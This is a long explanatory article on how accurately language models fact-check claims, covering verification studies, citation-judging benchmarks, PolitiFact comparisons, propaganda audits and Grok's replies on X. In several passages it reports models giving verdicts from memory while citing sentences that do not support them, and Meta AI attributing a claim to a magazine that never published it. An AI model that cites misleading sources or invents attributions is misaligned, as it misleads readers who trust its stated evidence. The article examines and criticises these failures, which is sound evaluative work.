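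As a remedy, Deng and colleagues train the model on two versions of each claim, a method they call REAL. The model learns to give the correct verdict and cite the evidence when all the sentences are present, and to answer "not enough information" and cite nothing when the evidence is removed. This made Llama's verdicts depend almost entirely on the evidence, and most of the effect carried over to scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims it had not been trained on.

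The researchers' statement that this does not reduce accuracy is true for most of the sets, but not for the climate claims, where the model was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training. Some of the lost verdicts may have been correct answers from memory. The tests also left out claims for which the original evidence was insufficient, so it is unclear how well the model recognises a claim that nobody has evidence for.

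### When an unchanged verdict is a fault

A verdict may stay the same after the cited sentences are deleted because the remaining sentences still justify it. GPT-4o-mini cited only 70% of the FEVER sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, so the first deletion often left some of that evidence in place. Annotators may also have missed other useful sentences. This explanation fits verdicts that change over several rounds of deletion, but those that stay the same through all four are more likely to come from the model's memory.

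The model may also answer from what it learned in training rather than from the evidence. In one example from Deng and colleagues, the claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the researchers removed the sentence that established this, Llama still answered "supported" and cited another sentence that did not establish it. The verdict was correct, but the citation would mislead anyone who relied on it.

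Relying on memory is riskier when facts are obscure or have changed. A model is unlikely to have learned the number of crashes on Mill Road from its training. If a verifier gave the same verdict without the police log, it would be guessing, even if the verdict was correct. Removing the evidence therefore doesn't show whether a model knows the answer or is guessing. Asking the same question several times without evidence helps a little, because guesses are more likely to vary, but a model can also be consistently wrong.

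Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) used repeated questions in this way in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They asked seven models about each claim without evidence and treated a model as confident if it always gave the same verdict. They then gave false evidence to models that were right and accurate evidence to models that were wrong. A separate test used events that happened after the models' training. The table covers confident verdicts from five of the models.

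| Model | Kept a correct verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict given accurate evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict about a later event |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 40.8% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 29.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 30.8% | 94.8% |

GPT-4o-mini changed about 60% of its correct verdicts when it was given false evidence, but only 25% of its wrong ones when it was given accurate evidence. The gap may be due more to the texts than to the model's resistance to correction. GPT-4o wrote the false evidence specifically to contradict the truth, while the accurate evidence came from existing fact-checking datasets and may have been less direct. If so, these verifiers were responding to how clearly the evidence was argued, much like the judges who accepted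 plausible explanations.

The high scores on later events are also limited evidence that a model can check claims, because all 3,995 of those claims were true. A model could have scored very well by accepting any claim that came with a news report.

Sun and colleagues reward a verifier for resisting false evidence, while Deng and colleagues reward one for withholding a verdict when it has no evidence. These aims can conflict, because a verifier that relies only on the supplied text cannot tell when that text is false. Deng and colleagues did not test theirs on false evidence. A system that searches the open web would probably be safest if it kept the verdict based on the documents separate from the model's own answer. It could report the first and flag the claim for a person to review when the two differ.

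### Checking citations

Some verifiers only check whether a cited source supports a statement. They don't have to search for evidence, and they should have less opportunity to rely on memory. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 624 pairs of a statement and a web page cited for it, and asked them to judge whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the statement. One statement described the Taylor series as a finite sum but cited a textbook page that defines it as an infinite one, so the page is relevant but contradicts the statement.

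The judges' agreement with the reference labels on whether the page supported the statement ranged from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.70. The differences in their F1 scores on this question could be due to chance. Agreement on relevance was lower and varied more, from 0.32 to 0.64. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy.

The researchers deliberately introduced errors into about 60% of the statements, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect. The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the plainest. Their main fault was rejecting good citations. According to the labels, 115 of the 624 pages supported the statement, and the judges wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of them. An editor using such a judge to screen a report could rely fairly well on its approvals but would need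 to recheck many of its rejections.

### When models supply the reference labels

The labels in that test came largely from models. Six models judged all the pairs. All six agreed on 870 of the 1,248 decisions, and a human reviewer then confirmed those and settled the other 378.

Two of the eight judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were among the six models that supplied the labels. Unless they changed their answers between runs, they would match the label on about 70% of the decisions. GPT-5-mini ranked first on relevance and Opus ranked first on support. Leung and colleagues say that the overlap does not drive their main findings, and point to the decisions settled by a person as an independent check. On those decisions, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini, which had not supplied any labels, overtook Opus on support. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Opus, since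 it leaves out every case on which the six models agreed.

The labels may also be too strict. About 250 statements had no deliberate error, but only 115 pages counted as supporting their statement, so more than half of the citations the researchers had not altered were labelled as not supporting their statements. Either many of the original report's citations were bad, or the six models shared a tendency to reject good citations and the reviewer did not correct it. A test scored with the same labels can't show which explanation is right.

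FactArena relies on models even more heavily. Four of the 16 models it tested also served as judges, although none judged its own output. In about 13,000 comparisons, they chose the model that had done better at splitting the claim into parts, gathering evidence or justifying the verdict. The judges also wrote the guidelines for what counts as a good split, using the tested models' answers.

The resulting ranking differs considerably from a ranking by accuracy, the share of claims given the correct verdict. OpenAI's o3 came first with an accuracy of 65.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 came second with 55.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 66.5%, but came fourth. Llama 4 Maverick came twelfth with 60.9%. Lin and colleagues see this as a sign that accuracy alone misses important skills. It could also mean that the judges preferred well-presented work even when it led to the wrong verdict.

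Five people repeated 100 of the comparisons, and the panel matched their choices 75% of the time, or 69% without the guidelines. The judge o4-mini matched them 85% of the time on its own. Individual judges agreed with the panel's majority 92.5% of the time, but this is a weaker check because each judge's own vote counted towards that majority and models tend to agree with one another.

Lin and colleagues took 85 claims that every contestant had judged correctly and had o4-mini reverse their meaning. Average accuracy fell from 100% on the original claims to 68% on the reversed ones. This suggests that models may recognise familiar statements better than they reason about them, but some of the fall was inevitable because the researchers had chosen claims that no contestant got wrong. Faulty labels could also explain some of it.

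The longer Schmeichel claim shows how that can happen. Its official label was "refuted", although nothing in it is clearly false and it correctly states that Peter won the award in 1992 and 1993. The label probably carried over from the reversed version, which denied that he won it in the early 1990s. FactArena therefore marked GPT-4o correct, although the verdict rested on a statement GPT-4o had added to the claim, and marked o3 wrong for accepting a claim that was essentially true.

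### How stable the scores are

Automated scores can change from one run to the next, even with the same texts and method. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated a test with identical inputs, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed. The number of correct verdicts differed by only one on each dataset, because the changes nearly cancelled out.

The problem is worse when a system must first find the claims in a long text. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined VeriScore, a program that uses a model to extract claims from an answer and checks each against ten web search results. When they ran it twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

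The choice of source mattered more. VeriScore found support for an average of 35% of the claims in biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B when it searched the web, but only 14% in the same biographies when it used the person's Wikipedia article. VeriScore scores an unsupported claim the same as a false one, so a true detail that Wikipedia omits counts against the model that wrote the biography. Changing the source also changed the ranking of the models under test.

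On a set of short questions about common misconceptions, replacing GPT-4o with an open model as the judge changed up to a third of the grades. Amatya and colleagues compared five methods of training models to be more factual, and found that the source and the judge each affected the scores more than any method did.

Two of the researchers then checked 300 of VeriScore's claims by hand. Both decided that 24 of them were not claims. They agreed 78% of the time on whether a claim was supported (kappa = 0.50). Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Like the citation judges, it was much more reliable when it found support than when it found none.

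## How often do models' verdicts match those of professional fact-checkers?

GPT-4o matched the verdicts of professional fact-checkers on 27% of claims when it answered from memory. When researchers gave it summaries of the fact-checkers' articles, it matched their verdicts on 86% of the same claims. Agreement depends on the model, which claims researchers choose, how many labels they use and whether the model can look up an existing fact-check.

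DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, obtained both figures using claims from PolitiFact. This American organisation rates statements by politicians and social media users on a six-point scale, which the researchers described to the models roughly as follows:

- True: accurate, with nothing significant missing
- Mostly true: accurate but in need of clarification
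- Half true: partly accurate, but leaves out important details or takes things out of context
- Mostly false: contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts
- False: not accurate
- Pants on fire: not accurate, and ridiculous

The main comparison used 6,137 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and October 2024. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek were given each claim with the name of whoever made it, and had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels or answer "not enough information". The newest model dates from March 2025, so all of them are now well behind the best available. The table shows results for nine of the set-ups, with and without six summaries of PolitiFact articles supplied to the model.

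| Model | Macro F1 without summaries | Macro F1 with summaries | Accuracy without summaries | Accuracy with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 | 20% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 26% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 | 27% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 | 32% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 | 31% | 85% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 | 42% | 87% |
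| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 | 29% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 0.57 | 0.81 | 61% | 84% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 | 77% | 92% |
| Always answering "false" | 0.08 | – | 31% | – |

The standard models did badly from memory alone. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 matched fewer of the fact-checkers' verdicts than they would have by answering "false" every time. Their macro F1 was still higher than that strategy would have achieved, because they correctly labelled some claims that the fact-checkers had not rated "false".

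Reasoning helped only a little. The four reasoning models scored between 0.03 lower and 0.12 higher in macro F1 than a standard model from the same developer, an average gain of about 0.04. One claim in the archive was that the government shutdowns of 2013 and 2018 each cost the American economy billions of dollars, and a model that has not learned what a shutdown costs is unlikely to work it out by reasoning for longer.

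### Summaries that contained the verdict

DeVerna and colleagues recommend giving models carefully chosen evidence. They had GPT-3.5 summarise more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles, then used a search program to find the summaries most similar to each claim. Giving models these summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233%. The researchers concluded that models mainly lack access to the right information, not the ability to reason about it.

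The experiment does not support that conclusion, because the collection included the article on each claim tested, and every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The matching summary was among the six supplied for 98% of claims. Copying the verdict from that summary would have given the right answer 98% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o seems to have lost most of those points by answering "not enough information" when the summaries it was given included the verdict. When it did give a verdict, it was correct 97% of the time, averaged over the six labels.

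The 233% improvement is also large mainly because the starting scores were low. One Llama model improved by 351% and still reached only 0.66, while GPT-4o with web search improved by 21% and reached 0.92.

The gain shows that a model can match a claim to an existing fact-check and report the result, which is useful because people repeat false claims long after someone has debunked them. But the test was easier than the real task because the models received each claim as PolitiFact had recorded it, with the speaker's name. A claim on social media may be reworded and lack its source.

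To test whether models can verify a new claim, researchers would have to remove the article about it and supply the documents that PolitiFact consulted. Deleting the verdict from the end of the summary would not be enough, because DeVerna and colleagues had told GPT-3.5 to focus its summaries on each article's main conclusion. They came closest to such a test by accident, when the search program missed the matching summary for a few claims. The models should then have answered "not enough information", but they often gave a verdict anyway.

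### Web search and the sources it found

Web search raised GPT-4o's macro F1 by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by about 0.35, but lowered the scores of two Gemini models by about 0.05. DeVerna and colleagues call the overall benefit moderate, but this average combines models whose search worked well with models whose search hardly worked. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a web page in only 14 of its 6,137 answers.

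Some of GPT-4o's gain also came from looking up the answer. It linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 46% of its answers, and may have read it in other cases without citing it. Its score of 0.76 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle a claim that nobody has checked.

The two GPT models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news organisations and government websites. PolitiFact was the most cited source, and the top ten also included FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN. NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, rated nearly 99% of the sources as generally credible, according to Stanford's summary of the study, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

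DeVerna and colleagues also report a strong liberal bias in the cited sources, which remained when they left out PolitiFact. They measured it on a scale from −1, for sites that only Democrats had shared on Twitter, to +1, for sites that only Republicans had shared. PolitiFact scored about −0.3. Because the scale measures a site's audience rather than its reporting, a politically neutral search tool would also appear to lean left if Democrats simply shared more fact-checks. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the models, their search tools or the mix of sources on the web, but in any case a reader who distrusts the cited outlets may also distrust the verdict.

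### Six labels or two

Agreement looks much lower on a six-point scale than on a choice between true and false. Suppose fact-checkers have rated 60 claims, ten with each label. For each label, a model gets four claims exactly right and misses the other six by one step, with three errors in each direction for the four middle labels. Its accuracy is 40%. If the researchers then merge the top three labels into "true" and the bottom three into "false", the only remaining errors are three "half true" claims that the model called "mostly false" and three "mostly false" claims that it called "half true". The same answers are now 90% accurate (54 out of 60).

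Older results show a similar drop in accuracy with more labels. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hoes, Altay and Bermeo in which GPT-3 correctly labelled nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when choosing between two labels. With six, its accuracy ranged from 10% for "true" claims to 47% for "mostly true" ones.

Even a score of 70% may not be much better than always giving the same answer. In DeVerna and colleagues' set of claims, a model that always answered "false" would score 60% if the researchers counted "half true" claims as true, and 75% if they counted them as false.

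Some of the six-label errors have little to do with facts. GPT-4o with both search and summaries correctly labelled only 64% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated "pants on fire", compared with 93% to 98% for each of the other five labels. It probably called most of the rest "false". PolitiFact gave "false" to the claim that all McDonald's french fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland, and "pants on fire" to the claim that a video shows Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic". A model that swapped these two labels would score zero on both claims, even though it had correctly judged them untrue.

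### Newer models and the mix of claims

Researchers have tested newer models on different claims and scales, so the scores do not show how much models have improved on DeVerna and colleagues' task. *VeriTaS* (2026) tested eight models on claims from the first three months of 2026, with and without web search. It scored them by mean squared error, the average squared distance between a model's rating and the reference rating, so a near miss adds much less to the error than a complete reversal. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error in both conditions and outperformed two systems built specifically for fact-checking. Almost all the models did worst on claims about videos, and many were strongly biased towards rating claims as "compromised", the benchmark's unfavourable verdict.

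*From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) found a similar lean in true-or-false verdicts on redacted claims. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false claims. Seven commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, scored from 62% (GPT-5.4 mini) to 79% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The researchers turned reasoning off or down for the newer OpenAI and Google models, which may have lowered their scores.

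GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 called 68% to 70% of the true claims false. For GPT-5.4 mini to average 62%, it must have recognised about 31% of the true claims and 93% of the false ones. Its plain accuracy would then depend heavily on the mix of claims:

| Share of claims that are true | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 × 0.31 + 0.50 × 0.93 | 62% |
| 25% | 0.25 × 0.31 + 0.75 × 0.93 | 78% |
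| 11% | 0.11 × 0.31 + 0.89 × 0.93 | 86% |

Claims rated "true" or "mostly true" made up 25% of DeVerna and colleagues' set and 11% of the claims in the PolitiFact figures that Wack and Warren cite. Fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful, so a model that tends to judge claims false scores well on their archives. The same model would be much less accurate on the ordinary statements a user might ask about, most of which are true.

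The newest models can score very highly on narrower tasks. *SciTrue* (2026) combined several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, to judge scientific claims, and reached 96.2% on a measure that scores the claims in pairs. The team also found that the order in which the organisers had released the data revealed the labels, so a system could have used it to score well without checking any claims. They corrected for this.

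### Before and after a fact-check appears

From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once just before publishing their article on it and again afterwards. In August the charity reported that the models had made 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 before publication and 6 after.

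Full Fact does not give the number of questions, so the error rate cannot be calculated from the 39 errors. It also sometimes counted the same error by several models as one, and the 33 entries from before publication contain 60 wrong answers. Grok appears in 23 of these entries and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the trial, appears in 7, but it is unclear whether the reporters put every question to every model.

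Of those 33 entries, 27 concern a picture or video, which fits *VeriTaS*'s finding that video claims are the hardest. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight as real. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences. Gemini 3.1 Pro said genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated.

OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the image files, and that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary chatbot. The models may not have received some of the images, but in that case their answers should have stated this. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. Full Fact had already put its articles online by then, so the retest does not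 show how the website would have answered before publication.

Models often gave more accurate answers after Full Fact published its articles. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture now rejected it, and some corrected answers cited the articles. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrongly called the market fire AI-generated. Grok dropped a quotation it had misattributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then incorrectly said that he was not the mayor.

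Morgan Wack and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but 76% of those that none had, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The comparison may exaggerate the effect of a fact-check, since fact-checkers tend to pick prominent falsehoods that other reliable sources also cover. The 76% figure also doesn't prove that models can verify new claims, because all the narratives were false and a tendency to doubt everything would have raised the score.

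### Tests that contain only false claims

The same problem affects a widely reported test by NewsGuard and the American public broadcaster NPR. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. In July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

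NPR checked whether each answer challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three was a debunk, one that did none was a complete failure, and anything in between was muddled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel counts 12 complete failures in 180 answers, which leaves roughly 33 muddled ones. The failure rate is therefore 7%, or about 25% if muddled answers count as failures.

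One answer from Meta AI fell between a debunk and a complete failure. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

Search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results, or 15%. NPR counted a page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page with one accurate link and several false ones passed. That rule favoured the search engines, which strengthens the case for the chatbots. But the four engines included Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the average failure rate. The test also covered only 15 stories, which is a small sample regardless of the number of answers.

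The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries mostly debunked the stories, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed on most of those. A good result for chatbots therefore does not mean that every product combining a language model with a search engine will do well.

NewsGuard reports higher failure rates in its own audits. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims from the news more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That audit used only ten claims, so one unusually hard claim could noticeably change the result.

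Refusals make such audits hard to compare. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate at which chatbots spread false information had doubled in a year. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* gives the figures behind the headline:

| Chatbots' response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
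| Other answers, presumably mostly debunks | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots had stopped declining questions and started searching the web, so both wrong and right answers became more common. The share of their answers that were false rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, so the chatbots got worse by that measure, but their error rate did not double.

A later audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), counted refusals as failures. It found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap came mainly from the Chinese chatbots' refusals to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The scoring in the table above would not have counted those refusals as false answers, so the gap would have been much smaller.

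Web access can make a model's fact-checking better or worse, depending on what the search returns. In NPR's test, ChatGPT's answer included a note that the reported number of signatures on a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media. NewsGuard found that when DeepSeek was asked about the petition in Mandarin, its answer cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik and repeated the claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Copilot's answer cited a fake news site that French authorities have linked to the Chinese government.

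### Counting smaller errors

NPR judged only the gist of each answer. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* counts any factual mistake, such as a wrong date or number, and found at least one in about 30% of chatbots' answers to questions about the news. The two standards give very different results because an answer contains many details. If each answer made ten factual statements and each statement had a 96.5% chance of being right, about 30% of answers would contain an error (0.965^10 ≈ 0.70). Forum AI used model judges to find the mistakes, and they agreed with the consensus of its human experts 86% of the time, so some of the 30% may be the judges' own errors.

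Full Fact has also tested chatbots on everyday civic questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions. Unlike in the propaganda tests, the typical failures were presenting old rules or figures as current, or giving the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer can mislead someone in Scotland about what they are entitled to, even if it contains no invented facts. In a handful of cases, a model's answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent,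 so a test that asks each question once could score the model as right or wrong depending on which answer it gave.

### Fact-checkers as the standard

PolitiFact supplied all the labels in DeVerna and colleagues' test, Full Fact judged the answers in its own tests, and NPR relied on NewsGuard's fact-checks. When a model's verdict differs from that of the only organisation consulted, the model may be wrong, or another fact-checker might agree with it.

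Disagreement is most likely on claims that mix fact and interpretation. Mike Pence, for example, said that American abortion law is closer to that of China and North Korea than to that of Western Europe, and PolitiFact rated the statement "mostly false". The verdict depends on which features of the laws one compares, and a different fact-checker could reasonably have chosen "half true" or "false". A purely factual claim, such as one about who grows McDonald's potatoes, doesn't require a choice of this kind. AVeriTeC's annotators, who were not professional fact-checkers, fell well short of full agreement even when they had the evidence.

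Fact-checkers' verdicts are therefore a good standard for whether a claim is broadly accurate or plainly false, but a weak one for telling neighbouring labels apart. If two organisations gave the same label to 75% of claims, a model that always agreed with one would score only 75% against the other. To interpret such a score, researchers would need both organisations to rate the same claims independently. A model that agreed with each organisation as often as they agreed with each other would match their verdicts as well as a professional does. Sternlicht and colleagues applied a similar test to people who rated speeches.

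Models also disagree with one another. *Beyond Benchmarks*, published by the fact-checking company Lenz, gave five leading models 1,000 claims submitted by Lenz's users and reports that at least one model disagreed with the others on 63% of them. Disagreement can be this frequent even when each model usually gives the most common verdict. If each did so independently 82% of the time, all five would agree on only 37% of claims (0.82⁵ ≈ 0.37).

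A model can also reach a fact-checker's verdict for different reasons. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B on ten recent false claims, and all three called most of them incorrect. GPT-5's reasoning matched people's in 65% of cases, Claude's in 28% and Qwen's in 12%. In the larger main test, the models' reasoning matched people's in only 10% to 19% of cases, but the researchers judged it acceptable in 80% to 87%. Most of the reasoning that differed from people's was still relevant to the claim, grounded in evidence and sufficient to refute it.

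## What has happened where models check claims in public?

On the social network X, people use language models as public fact-checkers in two ways. A user who doubts a post can reply to it with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the model built into the site, posts an answer underneath. A bot from the search company Perplexity does the same. A model can also propose a *Community Note*, a short correction that X attaches to a misleading post. Volunteers called contributors rate each proposed note, and X displays it only if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful.

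Grok answers users without human review, while human contributors decide whether a Community Note is shown. If somebody posted that Mill Road had fewer crashes after the speed limit changed, and Grok relied on the council's muddled table, its wrong verdict would appear under the post within about a minute. An AI writer could make the same mistake in a proposed note, but contributors who had seen the police log could reject the note before other readers saw it. That review takes hours and works only if enough people rate the note.

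### Who asks the bots, and about what

Wack and Warren cite a count of requests to Grok and Perplexity from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026). The paper has several versions with different figures. The February 2026 version reports 1,671,841 requests between February and September 2025, while the latest, from September 2026, reports 1,555,275. The latest version is also retitled *Fact-checking using AI* and adds two authors, Lin and Pennycook.

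According to the February version, fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people, so it does not on its own show that the bots are biased.

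In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied what else people want from the bot, using 169,137 exchanges in many languages from its first twelve weeks on X, in spring 2025. Users asked Grok to verify something in 17.8% of the exchanges and to supply general information in 36.6%. Others wanted a joke, a picture or support in an argument. About 77% of users appeared only once, but some of them probably asked more often, because the researchers had only a sample of exchanges.

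The median reply had 44 views and no likes, so it mainly informed the person who had asked. But even at 44 views each, 1.56 million replies would add up to about 68 million views.

### How often the bots agree with fact-checkers

The results on the bots' accuracy also differ between versions of Renault and colleagues' paper. In the February version, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity did so 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another significantly more often, 64.0% of the time. The latest version uses 188 posts, each rated by three professionals. Wack and Warren report that in this version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

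The latest figures are more reliable because they come from more posts, and they suggest that Grok agreed with any one professional about as much as another professional would have. The gap shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, which could easily be due to chance. About half of that change came from the fact-checkers agreeing less with each other, and the rest from Grok agreeing more with them. Wack and Warren don't specify in their summary whether the later figure is for the bot on X or for the same model accessed through a developer interface. In the February version, Grok did better through that interface than on X.

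The professionals disagree on four posts in ten, so matching them is also a modest achievement. Users had found these posts doubtful, and many were presumably hard to label.

The bots also disagreed with each other. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time and opposite ratings (one true, the other false) 13.6% of the time. In the remaining third of cases, their ratings differed less sharply.

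Wack and Warren found much higher agreement in 2026. A Perplexity model with web search agreed with 84% of Grok's true verdicts and 80% of its false ones. These percentages exclude claims that Perplexity could not resolve and Grok's mixed verdicts, where much of the milder disagreement would occur. The two models might also have found the same misleading pages, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either was right.

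*As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports from an earlier version of Renault and colleagues' paper that the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes deemed misleading. The bot and the note may both be right in some of these cases, because a post can state a fact correctly and still mislead by leaving out context.

### Breaking news and altered images

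The bots seem to be least reliable when a rumour is new. *Do Androids Dream of Corrective Tweets?*, an observational study presented in April 2026, found that Grok's accuracy was lowest when misinformation first appeared and improved as experts commented on it.

Grok can search current posts on X, but in the first hours after a rumour appears, those posts may mostly repeat it. Many people want an answer that early, and half of the requests for verification in Bobek and colleagues' sample came within about six hours of the post.

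During the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, X users asked Grok whether images and reports from the war were genuine. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material. At other times it answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers, including Factnameh, which checks claims about Iran in Persian. Those answers depended on verdicts that people had already published.

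Chatbots can also disagree about whether an image is authentic. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly identified an altered photograph from Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping as authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, while Copilot answered that there was not enough evidence.

Such failures attract attention, but the queries behind them may not be typical. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 5% of the queries that Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic, and roughly 90% were about whether a stated claim was true.

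### Grok's verdicts on doubted posts

Wack and Warren wanted to know how much of what people doubt is true. They took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true" or "factcheck this" to ask Grok to check a post, which gave them 47,899 queries. They set aside deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, which left 29,294.

Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of these posts and judged 51.4% of them true. The share was similar across subjects, from 49% for religion and identity to 58% for science and the environment. The overall share rose only to 53.2% when the researchers excluded queries that seemed rhetorical, such as those mocking the poster.

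These are Grok's verdicts, and Wack and Warren did not have people check the posts themselves. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to sort Grok's answers into categories, and two people confirmed on a sample that it usually did so correctly. The 51.4% excludes posts on which Grok gave no clear verdict. Of all the posts it answered, Grok judged 40% true and 38% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20% and declined to judge 2%.

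If the figure is roughly right, the posts people doubt are very different from the claims professional fact-checkers examine. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". This is probably because most organisations choose which claims to check, while Grok answers whatever users ask. Wisconsin Watch, an American news organisation that, unlike most, answers questions from its readers, rated 74% of its claims true, which supports this explanation.

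Readers usually could not tell from Grok's answers what sources it had used. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict without any evidence.

Community Notes are easier to check because their writers cite sources, but few posts have one. X displayed a note on 968 of the 29,294 posts, or 3.3%, and contributors had not proposed one for 84%. Grok gave about 31 answers for every post with a displayed note. It was also faster, with a median delay of 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok about the post.

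The two systems often agreed. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Grok judged about 150 posts true even though X displayed notes in which contributors called them misleading. In 37% of these cases, the contributors objected to the framing, missing context or a minor detail but did not dispute the main claim. Most of the rest were presumably disagreements about the facts.

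Readers who doubt a true post also can't get reassurance from Community Notes, because X's software never displays notes stating that a post is not misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample. On average, raters marked them helpful 61% of the time, compared with 50% for notes calling a post misleading.

### Notes that models write

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI writers that propose Community Notes. X labels these notes as AI-generated for the contributors who rate them and decides whether to display them by the same method as notes by people. That method is not a simple majority vote. In outline, it predicts each rating as

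predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

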